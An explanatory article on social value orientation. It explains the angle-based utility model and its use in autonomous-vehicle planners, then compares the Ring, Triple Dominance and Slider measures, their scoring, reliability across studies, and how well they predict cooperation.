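# Social value orientation: measuring how much people weigh others' payoffs, and using that weight in robot and vehicle planning

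## What the angle means and why vehicle engineers took it up

Social value orientation (SVO) is the relative weight a person gives to their own and another person's payoffs when one choice determines both. Psychologists have measured it since the late 1960s with games in which people divide money or points, and they usually express it as an angle. At 0° a person counts only their own payoff, at 45° they weigh both equally, and at 90° they count only the other person's. At negative angles, they count the other person's gain as a loss. Since 2019, engineers have used this angle in the software that steers autonomous vehicles, partly to predict what human drivers will do and partly to set how considerate the vehicle is.

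### The payoff plane

Suppose a person has to choose between two ways of splitting money with a stranger they will never meet. Under one split the person gets $100 and the stranger gets $50. Under the other, each gets $85. The stranger has no move to make, so fear of retaliation and hope of a return favour play no part. Someone who cares only about their own money takes the $100. Someone who takes the even split pays $15 so that the stranger gets $35 more. (They may also just like equal shares. The angle describes only the weight on the stranger's money and leaves a taste for equality out.)

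Each split can be plotted as a point, here (100, 50) and (85, 85), with one's own payoff on the horizontal axis and the other person's on the vertical axis. A person's orientation is an arrow from the origin in the direction they would most like the outcome to move, and the SVO angle is the angle between that arrow and the own-payoff axis. There are four standard types. An individualistic person wants as much as possible for themselves and is indifferent to the other, so their arrow lies along the own-payoff axis, at 0°. A prosocial person wants the largest joint payoff, so their arrow points up and to the right, at 45°. An altruistic person wants only to increase the other's payoff, so their arrow points straight up, at 90°. A competitive person wants the largest possible lead over the other, so their arrow points down and to the right, at −45°.

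The competitive type is the least intuitive of these, and an example from Van Lange, Schippers and Balliet (2010), in *Who volunteers in psychology experiments*, makes it easier to see. A person chooses among three splits of points:

| Split | Self | Other | Lead over the other | Joint payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 480 | 80 | 400 | 560 |
| B | 540 | 280 | 260 | 820 |
| C | 480 | 480 | 0 | 960 |

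The individualistic choice is B and the prosocial choice is C. The competitive choice is A because it gives the largest lead over the other person, even though B is better for both people. Using a questionnaire of nine such choices, researchers usually classify 50–60% of people as prosocial, 30–40% as individualistic and 8–15% as competitive, according to Van Lange and colleagues.

The types are points on a continuous scale, and most of the engineering work uses the scale. Ackermann, Fleiss and Murphy (2013) define SVO in general terms by the weights a person attaches to their own and other people's outcomes, and those weights can take any value between the ones that define the types.

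### The exchange rate

The angle becomes a formula once it supplies those weights. Utility, meaning what the person is modelled as maximizing, is

U = cos(φ) · own + sin(φ) · other

where φ is the SVO angle. At 0° the weights are 1 and 0, and at 90° they are 0 and 1. At 45° both are about 0.71, and it does not matter that they fail to add up to one, since multiplying both by the same number leaves the ranking of the splits as it was. Geometrically, U is the distance that a split reaches along the person's arrow.

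The angle φ determines how much another person must gain before someone will give up some of their own payoff. If the person gives up s units and the other gains g units, the person's utility changes by −s · cos(φ) + g · sin(φ). For angles between 0° and 90°, this change is positive exactly when g/s is larger than cos(φ)/sin(φ), which is cot(φ). So a person gives up one unit only if the other gains more than cot(φ) units. This threshold is 1 at 45°, about 1.7 at 30°, about 2.7 at 20°, and almost 6 at 10°. At 0°, no gain is large enough. Negative angles work the same way, with harm in place of help. At −45°, a person gives up one unit whenever doing so makes the other lose more than one.

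In the opening example, the person gives up $15 so that the other gains $35, a ratio of 2.33, so anyone with an angle above about 23° takes the even split. In the choice among three splits, a person who moves from B to C gives up 60 points and the other gains 200, which raises the ratio to 3.33 and lowers the threshold to about 17°. A person can therefore make the prosocial choice there while weighing the stranger's points less than a third as much as their own. The type names are coarser than the angle, and calling someone's choices "prosocial" does not imply that they weigh the two payoffs almost equally.

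### Where the idea came from

The concept grew out of experiments on cooperation and competition in two-person games. Van Lange and colleagues recall that, largely to the researchers' surprise, the same person behaved quite consistently across interactions and situations, which suggested a stable motive. But an ordinary game doesn't reliably show what that motive is, because people's choices also depend on what they expect the other player to do. Someone who refuses to cooperate may be greedy, may want to win, or may only expect the other player to refuse too.

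In 1968 David Messick and Charles McClintock dealt with this by breaking the games up. In a "decomposed" game, one person alone picks among splits, as in the examples above, so expectations about the other's move don't affect the choice. Griesinger and Livingston added the geometry in *Toward a model of interpersonal motivation in experimental games* (1973). Their model has one parameter, which they called motivational orientation, for the relative weights on one's own and the other player's outcomes. The motives that earlier researchers had defined separately are particular values of this parameter.

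The same weights can also be put back into the full game, an approach vehicle engineers later borrowed. *Social Propensities* (2017) works through a Prisoner's Dilemma in which two cooperators get 8 each, two defectors get 4 each, and a lone defector gets 12 while the lone cooperator gets nothing. A selfish player gets 4 more by defecting, whatever the other does. If the rules and payoffs stay the same but both players value the sum of the two payoffs, mutual cooperation is worth 16 to each, one-sided cooperation 12 and mutual defection 8, so cooperating is better whatever the other does. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 4 and raises the other's by 8, an exchange rate of 2, so a player cooperates at any angle above about 27°.

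### A car that has to merge

An autonomous car nearing the end of a highway on-ramp may have to merge into dense traffic where the gaps are too short to enter. Its planner, the software that picks its path and speed for the next few seconds, needs a reward function to compare the options. This is a formula that scores each trajectory on such things as progress, comfort and distance from other vehicles. *RACE-SM* (Poots, 2024) defines one for this manoeuvre. The merging car's own score rises with its speed and falls if it is going faster than the car ahead, while a separate score for its neighbours falls if the merging car is slower than the car behind.

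The reward function alone does not determine the car's best path, because that path depends on what the driver in the next lane does, and that driver's best response depends on what the car does. The usual solution is to look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of plans in which no agent can do better by changing only its own plan.

A merging example with invented numbers shows the problem with modeling every driver as selfish. Suppose that opening a gap reduces the reward of the driver in the next lane by 2 units, through braking and delay, and that getting in is worth 5 units to the merging car, which will enter if a gap opens and otherwise wait. A driver at 0° compares −2 for opening the gap with 0 for holding position, and holds, so at equilibrium the gap stays closed and the car waits at the end of the ramp. Yet human drivers regularly open gaps, even though doing so slows them slightly and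 gains them nothing. A planner based on selfish drivers cannot predict such a gap before it appears, and when a driver does drop back, it cannot distinguish courtesy from inattention. Including the driver's angle in the model solves this, at least in theory. The driver opens the gap if cot(φ) is less than 5/2, which means at any angle above about 22°. The model can therefore predict different behavior on the same road with the same rewards, such as a driver at 30° letting the car in when one at 10° would not.

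Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019) made this argument in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, when they built the angle into a planner at MIT. Their leading example is a left turn across oncoming traffic, where, they wrote, an oncoming driver who maximized only their own reward "would never brake" for the turning car. This slightly overstates the case, because any sensible reward function counts a collision as a heavy loss, so a selfish driver will brake for a car that forces its way in. But a selfish driver won't give way to a car that would otherwise have waited. A planner that models other drivers as selfish must therefore either wait for a gap to appear by chance or force its way in.

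MIT News, reporting on the project, described the autonomous cars of the time as so conservative at four-way stops and other intersections that they created bottlenecks and were hard for other drivers to understand. Schwarting and colleagues cite an analysis of autonomous-car crashes in California, 57% of which involved a human driver rear-ending the autonomous car. They attribute many of these collisions to the car doing something the human had not anticipated. The figure is consistent with that explanation but does not establish it, because there is no comparison with ordinary cars.

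Caution was one reason to look for a better model of other drivers, and the differences between people were the other. Schwarting and colleagues describe earlier planners based on game theory as treating all agents as selfish and as deciding in the same way. Psychology already had a measure of how people depart from selfishness, and it adds only one variable per driver. They note that psychological studies classify roughly 40% of people as individualistic and 50% as prosocial, and conclude that a model that includes SVO will be more accurate than a purely selfish one. This is plausible, but the percentages support it less than they seem to. They come from people dividing money or points, and they vary with the sample. Van Lange and colleagues classified 57% of the psychology students they tested as prosocial, but only 36% of the economics students. Such figures don't show how many drivers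 on a given highway will open a gap.

### Slider score, inferred angle, assigned angle

"The SVO angle" now refers to numbers that people obtain in three different ways. The slider score is the angle psychologists compute from a person's answers to the Slider Measure, a questionnaire that Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf introduced in *Measuring Social Value Orientation* (2011). The inferred angle is the one an algorithm estimates from how someone drives or moves. The assigned angle is the one a designer gives to a vehicle, robot or simulated agent.

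The slider score differs from the φ of the utility formula, although both are angles in the same plane. Someone who gives the other person as much as possible in every question scores 61.39° instead of 90°, and a perfectly competitive person scores −16.26° instead of −45°. Murphy and colleagues explain that this is because the questions cover only part of the plane, and unevenly. Rescaling the score would not recover φ, because people with different values of φ can give the same answers to all six questions. For example, a person who maximized the formula at 25° would answer just as a person at 40° would, and both would score about 37°.

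An inferred angle has a different weakness because it depends on the reward function. In a laboratory the experimenter sets the payoffs, but on the road an engineer has to estimate how much a driver loses by braking. With the invented numbers above, a driver who opens a gap must have an angle of at least 22°. If the engineer had put the driver's loss at 4 units instead of 2, the same behaviour would imply an angle of at least 39°. The orientation itself may also vary between encounters. Van Lange and colleagues think people differ in how probable it is that they adopt a prosocial, individualistic or competitive orientation towards a new partner, and they allow that the situation can have a strong effect. On that view, a single merge is one sample from a driver's distribution of orientations and may do little to predict the next.

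An assigned angle is a setting rather than a measurement. Schwarting and colleagues suggest that a user could specify it or that it could change with the traffic, for instance to make the car more competitive during a merge. Poots trained merging cars at a range of angles between 0° and 90° and chose the 45° version to compare with other systems.

It is an open question whether these three numbers measure the same underlying quantity, and part of the case for using SVO in vehicles depends on the answer. To support giving a cooperative vehicle a prosocial angle, Schwarting and colleagues mention that prosocial people are fairer and more considerate than individualists and volunteer more. Psychologists had sorted those people by questionnaire, so the findings apply to a car with φ set to 45° only if that setting reproduces whatever the questionnaire measures in people.

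## How to measure a person's orientation

Psychologists mostly measure SVO with the Ring Measure, the Triple Dominance Measure or the Slider Measure. Each is a series of decomposed games, but the three measures offer different splits, so a person whose orientation stays the same can get different angles and even different type names.

### The Ring Measure

The Ring Measure, which Wim Liebrand introduced in 1984, is a questionnaire based on a circle in the payoff plane. The circle has 24 equally spaced points, each representing a split between oneself and another person. In each of 24 questions, a person chooses between two neighbouring points. The original circle is centred at zero for both people, so many of the splits involve losses (Sonnemans, van Dijk and van Winden, 2000, *Group Formation in a Public Good Experiment*). One sample item, from UBC Sauder's *Ring Measure of Social Values*,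 is a choice between $14.50 for oneself with a $3.90 loss for the other, and $13.00 for oneself with a $7.00 loss for the other. The second option leaves both people worse off, so it appeals only to someone who would give up money to make the other lose more.

Later researchers have often moved the circle so that nobody can lose money. Fariña, Rojek-Giffin and colleagues (2021), in *Social preferences correlate with cortical thickness of the orbito-frontal cortex*, put the centre at €15 for each person and used a radius of €15. One question offered a choice between €28 for oneself with €22.50 for the other person, and €29.50 with €18.90. The first option costs the chooser €1.50 and gives the other person €3.60 more, an exchange rate of 2.4, so anyone with an angle above about 22.5° should take it. From the centre of the circle, the two points lie at 30° and 15°, and 22.5° is halfway between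 them. In every question on the ring, a person who applies one fixed weight picks the point nearer their own angle.

To score the answers, a researcher treats each chosen split as an arrow from the centre of the circle and adds the 24 arrows together. The direction of the sum is the SVO angle, and its length shows how consistent the person was. If the person applies one fixed weight throughout, the sum is exactly twice the radius. Most of the arrows cancel even then, because half the questions are on the far side of the circle, where both options point away from what the person wants. Random answers cancel more fully, so their sum is usually shorter. Fariña and colleagues use the average arrow instead of the sum, so their maximum length is €30 divided by 24, or €1.25.

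The ring's main advantage is that its questions go all the way round, so it could detect even someone who wanted only to make the other person lose, although Fariña and colleagues found nobody like that. But the angle is less precise than it looks. The halfway marks between neighbouring points are 15° apart, so perfectly consistent people at 10° and 20° give the same 24 answers and both score 15°. Angles between the multiples of 15° appear only when someone's answers aren't fully consistent.

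Sonnemans and colleagues avoided this problem while trying to save time. They wanted to know how people felt about each of several partners, and 24 questions per partner would have taken too long, so they drew the whole circle on a screen and had people click on one point. A person who maximizes the utility formula clicks at their own φ, because that point on the circle lies farthest in the direction of their arrow. One click therefore recovers the angle without rounding, but there is no second answer to check it against.

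### The Triple Dominance Measure

The choice among 480/80, 540/280 and 480/480 in the previous section is the first item of the Triple Dominance Measure. The other eight items change the numbers only slightly. Van Lange, Otten and colleagues (1997) print all nine, with instructions, in *Development of Prosocial, Individualistic, and Competitive Orientations*. Participants are asked to imagine that they have been randomly paired with a stranger they will never knowingly meet, and that every point has value to both of them. Each of the nine items has one competitive, one individualistic and one prosocial option, and a person who chooses the same kind at least six times gets that label.

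People who make fewer than six choices of one kind get no label. In the first of the 1997 studies, which recruited 573 people on an Amsterdam campus, 248 were classified as prosocial, 164 as individualistic and 46 as competitive, and 115 (20%) were unclassified. Some of the unclassified people may have answered carelessly, but Liu, Stivers and colleagues (2024) point out in *Wherefore art thou competitors* that others may have taken a "portfolio approach", making five prosocial choices and four individualistic ones because they wanted a bit of both. Given the payoffs in the items, anyone who applied one fixed weight to all nine would make at least six choices of one kind, except at the exact angle where two options tie. So the unclassified people either answered carelessly or wanted something that a single weight does not describe.

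The nine items are so similar that they amount to one question asked nine times. In each, a person who chooses the prosocial option over the individualistic one gives up 50 to 70 points, and the other person gets 190 to 210 more. The first item's threshold of about 17° is therefore also the threshold for the prosocial label. Someone at 20° and someone at 80° get the same label, and altruists have no separate option because the prosocial split also gives the other person the most. However, the measure is short and easy to explain, and every item has a clearly competitive option.

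### The Slider Measure

Murphy and colleagues built the Slider Measure from four splits, one for each standard type: 50/100 for altruistic, 85/85 for prosocial, 100/50 for individualistic and 85/15 for competitive (own payoff first). Apart from rounding, these points lie on a circle of radius 50 centred at 50/50. A straight line joins each pair of points, and each of the six lines is one item. The person marks the split they like best on each line. In the paper version, each line has nine marked splits, evenly spaced from end to end. Nine optional items separate two kinds of prosocial motive and are not used to calculate the angle.

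The last column of this table holds the answers of an invented respondent.

| Item | One end | Other end | Types at the two ends | Respondent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85/85 | 85/15 | prosocial, competitive | 85/85 |
| 2 | 85/15 | 100/50 | competitive, individualistic | 100/50 |
| 3 | 50/100 | 85/85 | altruistic, prosocial | 85/85 |
| 4 | 50/100 | 85/15 | altruistic, competitive | 68/58 |
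| 5 | 100/50 | 50/100 | individualistic, altruistic | 75/75 |
| 6 | 100/50 | 85/85 | individualistic, prosocial | 93/68 |

The scoring rule is

slider score = arctan((mean to other − 50) / (mean to self − 50))

The respondent keeps 84.3 on average and gives 70.2. Subtracting 50 from each leaves 34.3 and 20.2, whose ratio is 0.587, and the angle with that tangent is about 30.4°, which counts as prosocial. The subtraction moves the arrow's starting point to the centre of the circle. Without it, even a perfect competitor, who keeps 90 and gives 38.3 on average, would score 23° and look prosocial.

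The respondent's choices of the middle of the line in items 4, 5 and 6 are harder to interpret than the score suggests. On a straight line, a person who maximizes the utility formula always chooses one end, unless they value every point on the line equally. Such indifference would require an angle of 45° in item 5 but about 22° in item 4, so no single φ produces both answers. The respondent may have liked 75/75 because it is equal, or may have been compromising between two motives.

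People who apply one fixed weight and are not indifferent on any line can get only seven scores: −16.26°, −7.82°, 7.82°, 28.6°, 37.09°, 52.91° and 61.39°. The most common score in Murphy and colleagues' data was 7.82°. People get this score if they maximize their own payoff on every line and give the stranger the full 85 in item 1, where doing so does not reduce their own payoff. The scale is continuous, but the scores between these seven come from people who stop partway along a line or whose answers do not fit one weight.

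### Why the category boundaries sit where they do

Murphy and colleagues worked out what a perfectly consistent person of each type would score, then put each boundary halfway between neighbouring types.

| Type | Angle in the payoff plane | Slider score if perfectly consistent | Range of scores that get the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 90° | 61.39° | above 57.15° |
| Prosocial | 45° | 37.09° to 52.91° | 22.45° to 57.15° |
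| Individualistic | 0° | −7.82° to 7.82° | −12.04° to 22.45° |
| Competitive | −45° | −16.26° | below −12.04° |

If the items covered the whole circle evenly, the boundaries would be at 67.5°, 22.5° and −22.5°. The actual middle boundary is close to 22.5°, but the outer two are further inward because the items often don't offer the split that people at the extremes prefer. An altruist would choose 50/100 every time, but only three of the six items include it. On the other three, the most an altruist can give the stranger is 85/85 twice and 100/50 once, and those answers also leave the altruist with a lot of money. The averages are 70 for self and 86.7 for the other, which gives a score of 61.39°. A competitor would always choose 85/15, which is also available on only three items, and scores −16.26°. No set of answers can produce a score outside these limits.

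Two types have a range of perfect scores because each is indifferent among all the splits in one item. In item 5, every split adds up to 150, so a prosocial person who cares only about the total may choose any of them. In item 1, the chooser always keeps 85, so a pure individualist may also choose any split.

The Slider Measure separates people least well at the competitive end. A perfect individualist and a perfect competitor give the same answers in items 3 to 6, and the individualist is indifferent in item 1, so only item 2 clearly separates them. If a perfect competitor chose 100/50 in item 2 instead of 85/15, the score would rise from −16.26° to −7.82° and the label would change to individualistic. This helps to explain why Liu and colleagues found far fewer competitors with the Slider Measure than with the Triple Dominance Measure. They also defend the uneven design because it concentrates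 on the most common preferences, and measuring the rare ones precisely would take more items.

### Angle or category

Murphy and colleagues recommend keeping the angle, because dividing it into categories discards information and statistical power. For example, people at 23° and 57° get the same label, while people at 22° and 23° get different ones. The case for categories is mostly practical, since they allow comparison with decades of earlier studies.

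That comparison is imprecise because the two measures use the same type names with different thresholds, so someone who answers both consistently can still be classified differently. The Triple Dominance Measure counts a person with a φ of 20° as prosocial, because its threshold is about 17°. On the Slider Measure, the same person scores 7.82° and counts as individualistic, because the threshold there is about 22°.

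As a compromise, *Social Value Induction and Cooperation in the Centipede Game* treats the three kinds of choice in the Triple Dominance Measure as separate subscales instead of sorting people into types. This leaves nobody unclassified, and a person who makes five prosocial and four individualistic choices has both numbers recorded.

People need to convert a slider score into a weight before using it in a model. *A flexible z-Tree and oTree implementation of the Social Value Orientation SliderMeasure* (Crosetto, Weisel and Winter, 2019) uses the score's tangent, which gives the weight on the other's payoff when one's own has a weight of 1. For the respondent above, the weight is 0.59. But since the slider score is not φ, its tangent is not a reliable estimate of the exchange rate someone would accept elsewhere. For example, a perfect competitor should have a weight of −1 but gets −0.29.

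### Money and screens

When choices are paid out in real money, being generous costs participants something. Researchers can limit the expense by paying out only a small sample of the choices. Murphy and colleagues drew four people by lottery in each session and carried out one decision from each, at half a Swiss franc per unit. The software by Crosetto and colleagues can also scale down all the amounts, in which case the 50 in the scoring rule shrinks by the same factor. The same pattern of answers then gives the same angle, though people may well be more generous with small sums than with large ones.

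When choices involve real money, the researcher also has to decide who pays whom. Murphy and colleagues arranged people in a ring, so that A gives to B, B gives to C, and so on until the last person gives to A. Everyone's choices can count, but people may be generous because they expect someone else to compensate them. Crosetto and colleagues added an alternative that pairs people and randomly selects whose choice to carry out after both have chosen. This limits such reasoning, but half of the choices never take effect. They mention a concern that people decide more coldly, or follow norms more closely, when a choice may not count.

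Imaginary points are free and suit large surveys, but people may present themselves as nicer than they are. Van Lange and colleagues checked for this in 1997 with a questionnaire on the tendency to give socially desirable answers, and found no significant difference among the three types. This is weak reassurance, because the check covered fewer than 120 people and the questionnaire had low internal consistency (0.49, where 1 would be perfect). The check also could not show whether the same people would have chosen differently for cash.

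The choice between paper and screen matters less. On paper, people mark their choice on the line and then write down the two amounts, so researchers can spot anyone who misunderstood the task by checking whether the two match. On a screen, the amounts change as the person moves the slider, and the software can shuffle the items and calculate the score. A continuous slider also allows splits between the nine printed ones. Crosetto and colleagues report that people can mark these points on paper too but very rarely do, so a nine-button version on screen loses little.

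### Which answers to throw out

Each instrument has its own test for inconsistent answers. The Triple Dominance Measure uses the six-of-nine rule. The Ring Measure uses the length of the summed arrow, and Fariña and colleagues required at least half the maximum length, which excluded 20 of 214 people. This cut-off is arbitrary but reasonably strict. Someone who tossed a coin for all 24 answers would reach only about 30% of the maximum on average and would have less than a one in ten chance of passing.

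A person can answer carefully and still get a short arrow. Someone who cares only about equality always picks the split in which the two payoffs are closer. On the ring, their choices cluster around two opposite points, one where both people do well and one where both do badly. The arrows cancel out, so the length test excludes this person despite 24 consistent answers. Their answers can still be used to measure their concern for equality. *Individual Choices in Dynamic Networks*, an experiment that used the same kind of ring, includes a separate equality score, calculated from the gaps between the payoffs each person chose.

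Researchers check answers to the Slider Measure for transitivity. If a person prefers the prosocial split to the individualistic one, and the individualistic to the competitive, they should also prefer the prosocial to the competitive. The six items cover every pair of the four points, so a researcher can treat an answer near one end as a preference for that end and check whether the preferences fit a ranking. Murphy and colleagues report that 98% of their participants passed, while only 55% of the same people were consistent on the Ring Measure. They conclude that almost everyone has well-defined preferences and that the ring measures them poorly. But the slider test is also much easier to pass than the Ring Measure's. Six choices can come out in 64 ways, and 24 of those fit some ranking, so more than a third of people who picked an end at random each time would pass.

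Answers in the middle of a line make the test ambiguous. If they count as ties, the invented respondent ranks the altruistic split equal to the individualistic one, and the individualistic split equal to the prosocial one, but clearly preferred the prosocial split to the altruistic one in item 3. The respondent fails under a strict rule that two splits tied with a third must also tie with each other, but passes under a looser rule that only forbids circular preferences. A researcher should decide which rule to use before seeing the data.

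Careless answers that go undetected favour some types over others. *Comparing the Slider Measure of Social Value Orientation with Its Main Alternatives* (Bakker and Dijkstra, 2021) found that the Slider Measure sorts random answers mostly into the cooperative and individualistic types. This is because someone who marks the middle of every line scores about 23°, just on the cooperative (prosocial) side of the boundary between them, and random answers scatter around roughly the same score. Someone who always marks the middle also passes the looser transitivity test, since all their votes are ties, so a separate check for people who gave the same response to every item is worthwhile.

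Leaving out inconsistent people is also a problem, because some of them had real preferences that the test could not detect. Fariña and colleagues therefore ran their analysis with and without the 20 inconsistent people. Including them made the effects smaller but did not change the conclusions.

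## How far the measurement can be trusted

Slider scores are fairly stable over months and even years, but they only weakly predict what people do. Someone can answer the six questions about splitting money the same way every time and still act differently in a real choice that also depends on other things.

### The same people, measured again

Murphy and colleagues compared the three questionnaires on 56 students, in three sessions a week apart. The students completed the Triple Dominance Measure and the Ring Measure in the first session, the slider and the Triple Dominance Measure in the second, and the ring and the slider in the third. The researchers used the repeated questionnaires to calculate test-retest reliability, meaning how closely the same people's scores agree on a second measurement. The correlation between the two sets of angles, where 1 would be perfect agreement, was 0.915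 for the 46 students who took the slider twice and 0.599 for the 44 who took the ring twice. On the slider, 89% of students kept the same type, compared with 70% on the Triple Dominance Measure and 68% on the ring.

The design slightly favours the slider, because its two sittings were one week apart and the ring's were two weeks apart. But an extra week is unlikely to explain such a large gap, and the students' answers were far less consistent on the ring even within a single sitting. The ring looks like a noisier measure of much the same thing. If both questionnaires measured exactly the same thing, their reliabilities would imply a correlation of about 0.74, and Murphy and colleagues found an average of 0.65.

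Later studies have mostly found lower reliability for the slider. Frei, Wehrli and colleagues (2025) ran the longest, reported in *Test–retest reliability of the SVO-Slider Measure and other psychometric measures*. They recruited 1,009 American online workers, paid them according to one randomly chosen decision, and invited them back five times over four years. De Matos Fernandes, Bakker and Dijkstra (2022), in *Assessing the test-retest reliability of the social value orientation slider measure*, followed 495 members of a representative Dutch panel, who divided imaginary points once a month for six months. Their paper also gives figures for two smaller tests, the three-month study in *Comparing the Slider Measure of Social Value Orientation with Its Main Alternatives* and the work on Argentine undergraduates in *Social Values Orientation Measure Scale* (Reyna, Belaus and colleagues, 2018).

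| Source | People | Time between sittings | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murphy and colleagues | 46 students | 1 week | 0.92 |
| Frei and colleagues | 820 online workers | 1 week | 0.79 |
| Reyna and colleagues | 155 students, unpaid | 1 week | 0.75 |
| Reyna and colleagues | 62 students, paid | 1 week | 0.35 |
| *Comparing the Slider Measure* | 86 students | 3 months | 0.60 |
| de Matos Fernandes and colleagues | Dutch panel of 495 | 1 to 5 months | 0.66 to 0.84 |
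| Frei and colleagues | 397 online workers | 4 years | 0.58 |

(Frei and colleagues give the three-month figure as 0.70 instead of 0.60. Two of the three people behind the Dutch panel ran the three-month study themselves, so the table follows them.)

The original 0.92 was probably somewhat high by chance. With only 46 people, the true figure could plausibly lie between about 0.85 and 0.95, and nearly all later estimates have fallen below that range, including the one from the much larger test over the same one-week gap. Differences between the samples may also matter, since students in a supervised session may be more attentive than people answering online for a few dollars.

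The 0.35 from Argentina is harder to explain. The small sample alone does not explain it, because even a generous margin of error reaches only to about 0.55. Payment alone does not explain it either, because Murphy and colleagues and Frei and colleagues also paid people for their choices and found much higher figures. Reyna and colleagues describe the slider's stability as adequate, but the comparison is still worth repeating.

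The correlation between a person's first score and later ones falls slowly over time. In the American data, it fell from 0.79 after a week to 0.67 after six months, 0.64 after two years and 0.58 after four. But the last two sittings, which were two years apart, correlated at 0.78, about as well as the first two did after a week. The Dutch data show a similar pattern, with correlations between neighbouring months rising from 0.75 at the start to 0.84 at the end. People may settle on a way of answering once they know the questions, or the more erratic ones may drop out. About a third of the Dutch panel had left by the sixth month. Because most studies measure people only once, the lower figures for the first sitting are the relevant ones.

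De Matos Fernandes and colleagues found an intraclass correlation of 0.78 in scores collected over six months. This means that roughly 78% of the variation in scores came from differences between people and 22% from the same person answering differently in different months. The scores had a standard deviation of 13°, so the typical error in a single score is about 13° × √0.22, or 6°. A person who scores 30° could have a long-run average from about 18° to 42°, a range that includes the 22.45° boundary between individualistic and prosocial. This is one reason de Matos Fernandes and colleagues, like the slider's inventors, advise against sorting people into types.

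The month-to-month changes averaged 6°, but around half were smaller than 1° and fewer than one in ten were larger than about 14°. Most people are therefore measured more reliably than the average suggests and a few much less reliably, and a single sitting does not show who those few are. The average is also a little low because de Matos Fernandes and colleagues first removed the 14% of responses that failed their consistency checks. Without such checks, careless answers would add more noise, and they would look like real changes of mind because random answers rarely get an unusual label.

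Frei and colleagues also checked which parts of the questionnaire were stable. Over four years, answers on the line between the altruistic and the competitive split had a correlation of 0.55, compared with 0.24 for the line between the altruistic and the prosocial split and 0.31 for the line between the individualistic and the competitive split. They conclude that whether a person takes the other's benefit into account is a lasting tendency, while how far they do so depends more on the situation. If so, the difference between 10° and 35° means more than the difference between 35° and 50°. But there is a simpler explanation for at least part of the gap in stability. Almost everyone in the Dutch panel gave nearly the same answer on the two less stable lines, and when people hardly differ, small slips are enough to change their order.

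Slider scores are generally more stable over time than a single choice in a game and less stable than scores on a personality questionnaire. In the same American sample, the amount people gave away in a Dictator Game, where one person divides a sum and the other has no say, had a four-year correlation of 0.45, and a choice in a Prisoner's Dilemma had one of 0.29. A very short test of agreeableness, a broad personality trait, had a correlation of 0.74 over three and a half years.

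### How many people are competitive?

Even stable scores would be of little use if another questionnaire meant to measure the same thing classified people differently. Liu and colleagues had answers to both the slider and the Triple Dominance Measure from 8,021 people, mostly students, in 31 countries and regions. The two questionnaires assigned the same type to 69.6% of the 6,672 people whom the Triple Dominance Measure could classify. Agreement ranged from 48% in South Africa to 81% in Switzerland, so the 74% that Murphy and colleagues found among their students may not hold in other countries.

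Most of the disagreements were between prosocial and individualistic, and they were about equally common in both directions, which is what noise would produce. But the Triple Dominance Measure classified far more people as competitive than the slider did: 13.7% of those it could classify, compared with 2.7% of the sample for the slider. Of the 913 people the Triple Dominance Measure classified as competitive, the slider classified 166 as competitive, 532 as individualistic and 215 as prosocial.

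Liu and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a separate competitive option on four of the slider's six items, and the answers support this explanation. On three of those four items, people classified as competitive by the Triple Dominance Measure answered no differently from individualists, and on the fourth the difference was small. The two groups differed clearly only on the two items that offer a separate competitive option.

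The missing options cannot be the whole explanation, however, because many of these people passed up the competitive choice when they had it. On the line from 85/15 to 100/50, the competitive end lies at −45° and the individualistic end at 0°, and their answers averaged −13°. A likely reason is that the competitive choice on that line takes less from the other person for each unit given up. A person gives up 15 units to make the other lose 35, or 2.3 for each unit, while in the Triple Dominance Measure the other person loses between 2.9 and 4 points for each point given up. Under the utility formula, someone at −20° would make the competitive choice in most of the Triple Dominance items but not on the slider. That person would count as competitive on one questionnaire and individualistic on the other without anyone having made an error.

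The extra competitors seem to be a distinct group. Liu and colleagues gave people a series of choices, such as whether to take one of three red apples or the only green one, when someone else would choose next. People whom the Triple Dominance Measure classified as prosocial left the other person a real choice 68% of the time, compared with 59% for individualists and 51% for competitors. Competitors also expected fewer strangers to return a lost wallet. If the extra competitors had been individualists who answered carelessly, the two groups' answers should have been more similar.

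The 2.7% and 13.7% figures are therefore each roughly the share of people who will give up a particular amount of their own payoff to get ahead, not the share of competitive people in the population. A researcher who wants to study competitive people will find more of them with the Triple Dominance Measure. Liu and colleagues found that, for predicting trust and consideration in general, the slider's angle did better than the types from either questionnaire.

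### Do the scores predict behaviour?

Murphy and colleagues tested whether slider scores predict cooperation by having 100 other people complete the questionnaire and then play a Prisoner's Dilemma once, with an anonymous partner and a chance of real payment. The correlation between the angle and the choice was 0.239. With only 100 people, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.05 to 0.42, but much larger bodies of evidence give similar results.

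*Social Value Orientation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Balliet, Parks and Joireman, 2009) combined 82 studies of social dilemmas, games in which each player gains by not cooperating but everyone does better if all cooperate. The average correlation between orientation and cooperation was 0.30, but it was 0.39 when participants played without money at stake and 0.23 when they played for money. A plausible reason is that people who like to appear generous can do so without giving anything up, both on a questionnaire and in an unpaid game, which raises the correlation. The lower figure is the better guide to choices in which people have something real to lose, and it is almost the same as the correlation in the original study.

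A later meta-analysis by Pletzer, Balliet and colleagues (2018), *Social Value Orientation, Expectations, and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, found a correlation of 0.32 between orientation and cooperation across 39 studies with 5,521 people. Players' expectations of what their partners would do correlated about twice as strongly with cooperation, at 0.63. Decomposed games exclude these expectations from the measurement, but actual games involve them. Expectations accounted for nearly two-fifths of the link between orientation and cooperation, since prosocial people expect more cooperation from others, and people who expect cooperation tend to cooperate, even if they are individualistic or competitive.

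Compared with other personality measures, 0.3 is a good result. Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet (2020), in *Personality and Prosocial Behavior*, gathered 770 studies covering 51 traits and six kinds of game. Social value orientation had the highest correlation with prosocial behaviour of any trait, at 0.26 after a correction for unreliable measurement, followed by proneness to guilt at 0.22. The correlation for social value orientation was 0.32 in the Dictator Game but about zero for people deciding whether to accept an offer in an Ultimatum Game. The utility formula gives some reason to expect the near-zero correlation. Rejecting an offer leaves both players with nothing, so anyone with an angle between 0° and 90° should accept, whatever their exact angle. Reyna and colleagues also found that predictions held in some games but not in others.

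Thielmann and colleagues point out that the correlations in their ranking may partly reflect similarity between the tasks, since the questionnaires and many of the games both ask people to divide money or points. For example, one of the slider's six lines, from 100/50 to 50/100, is practically a Dictator Game.

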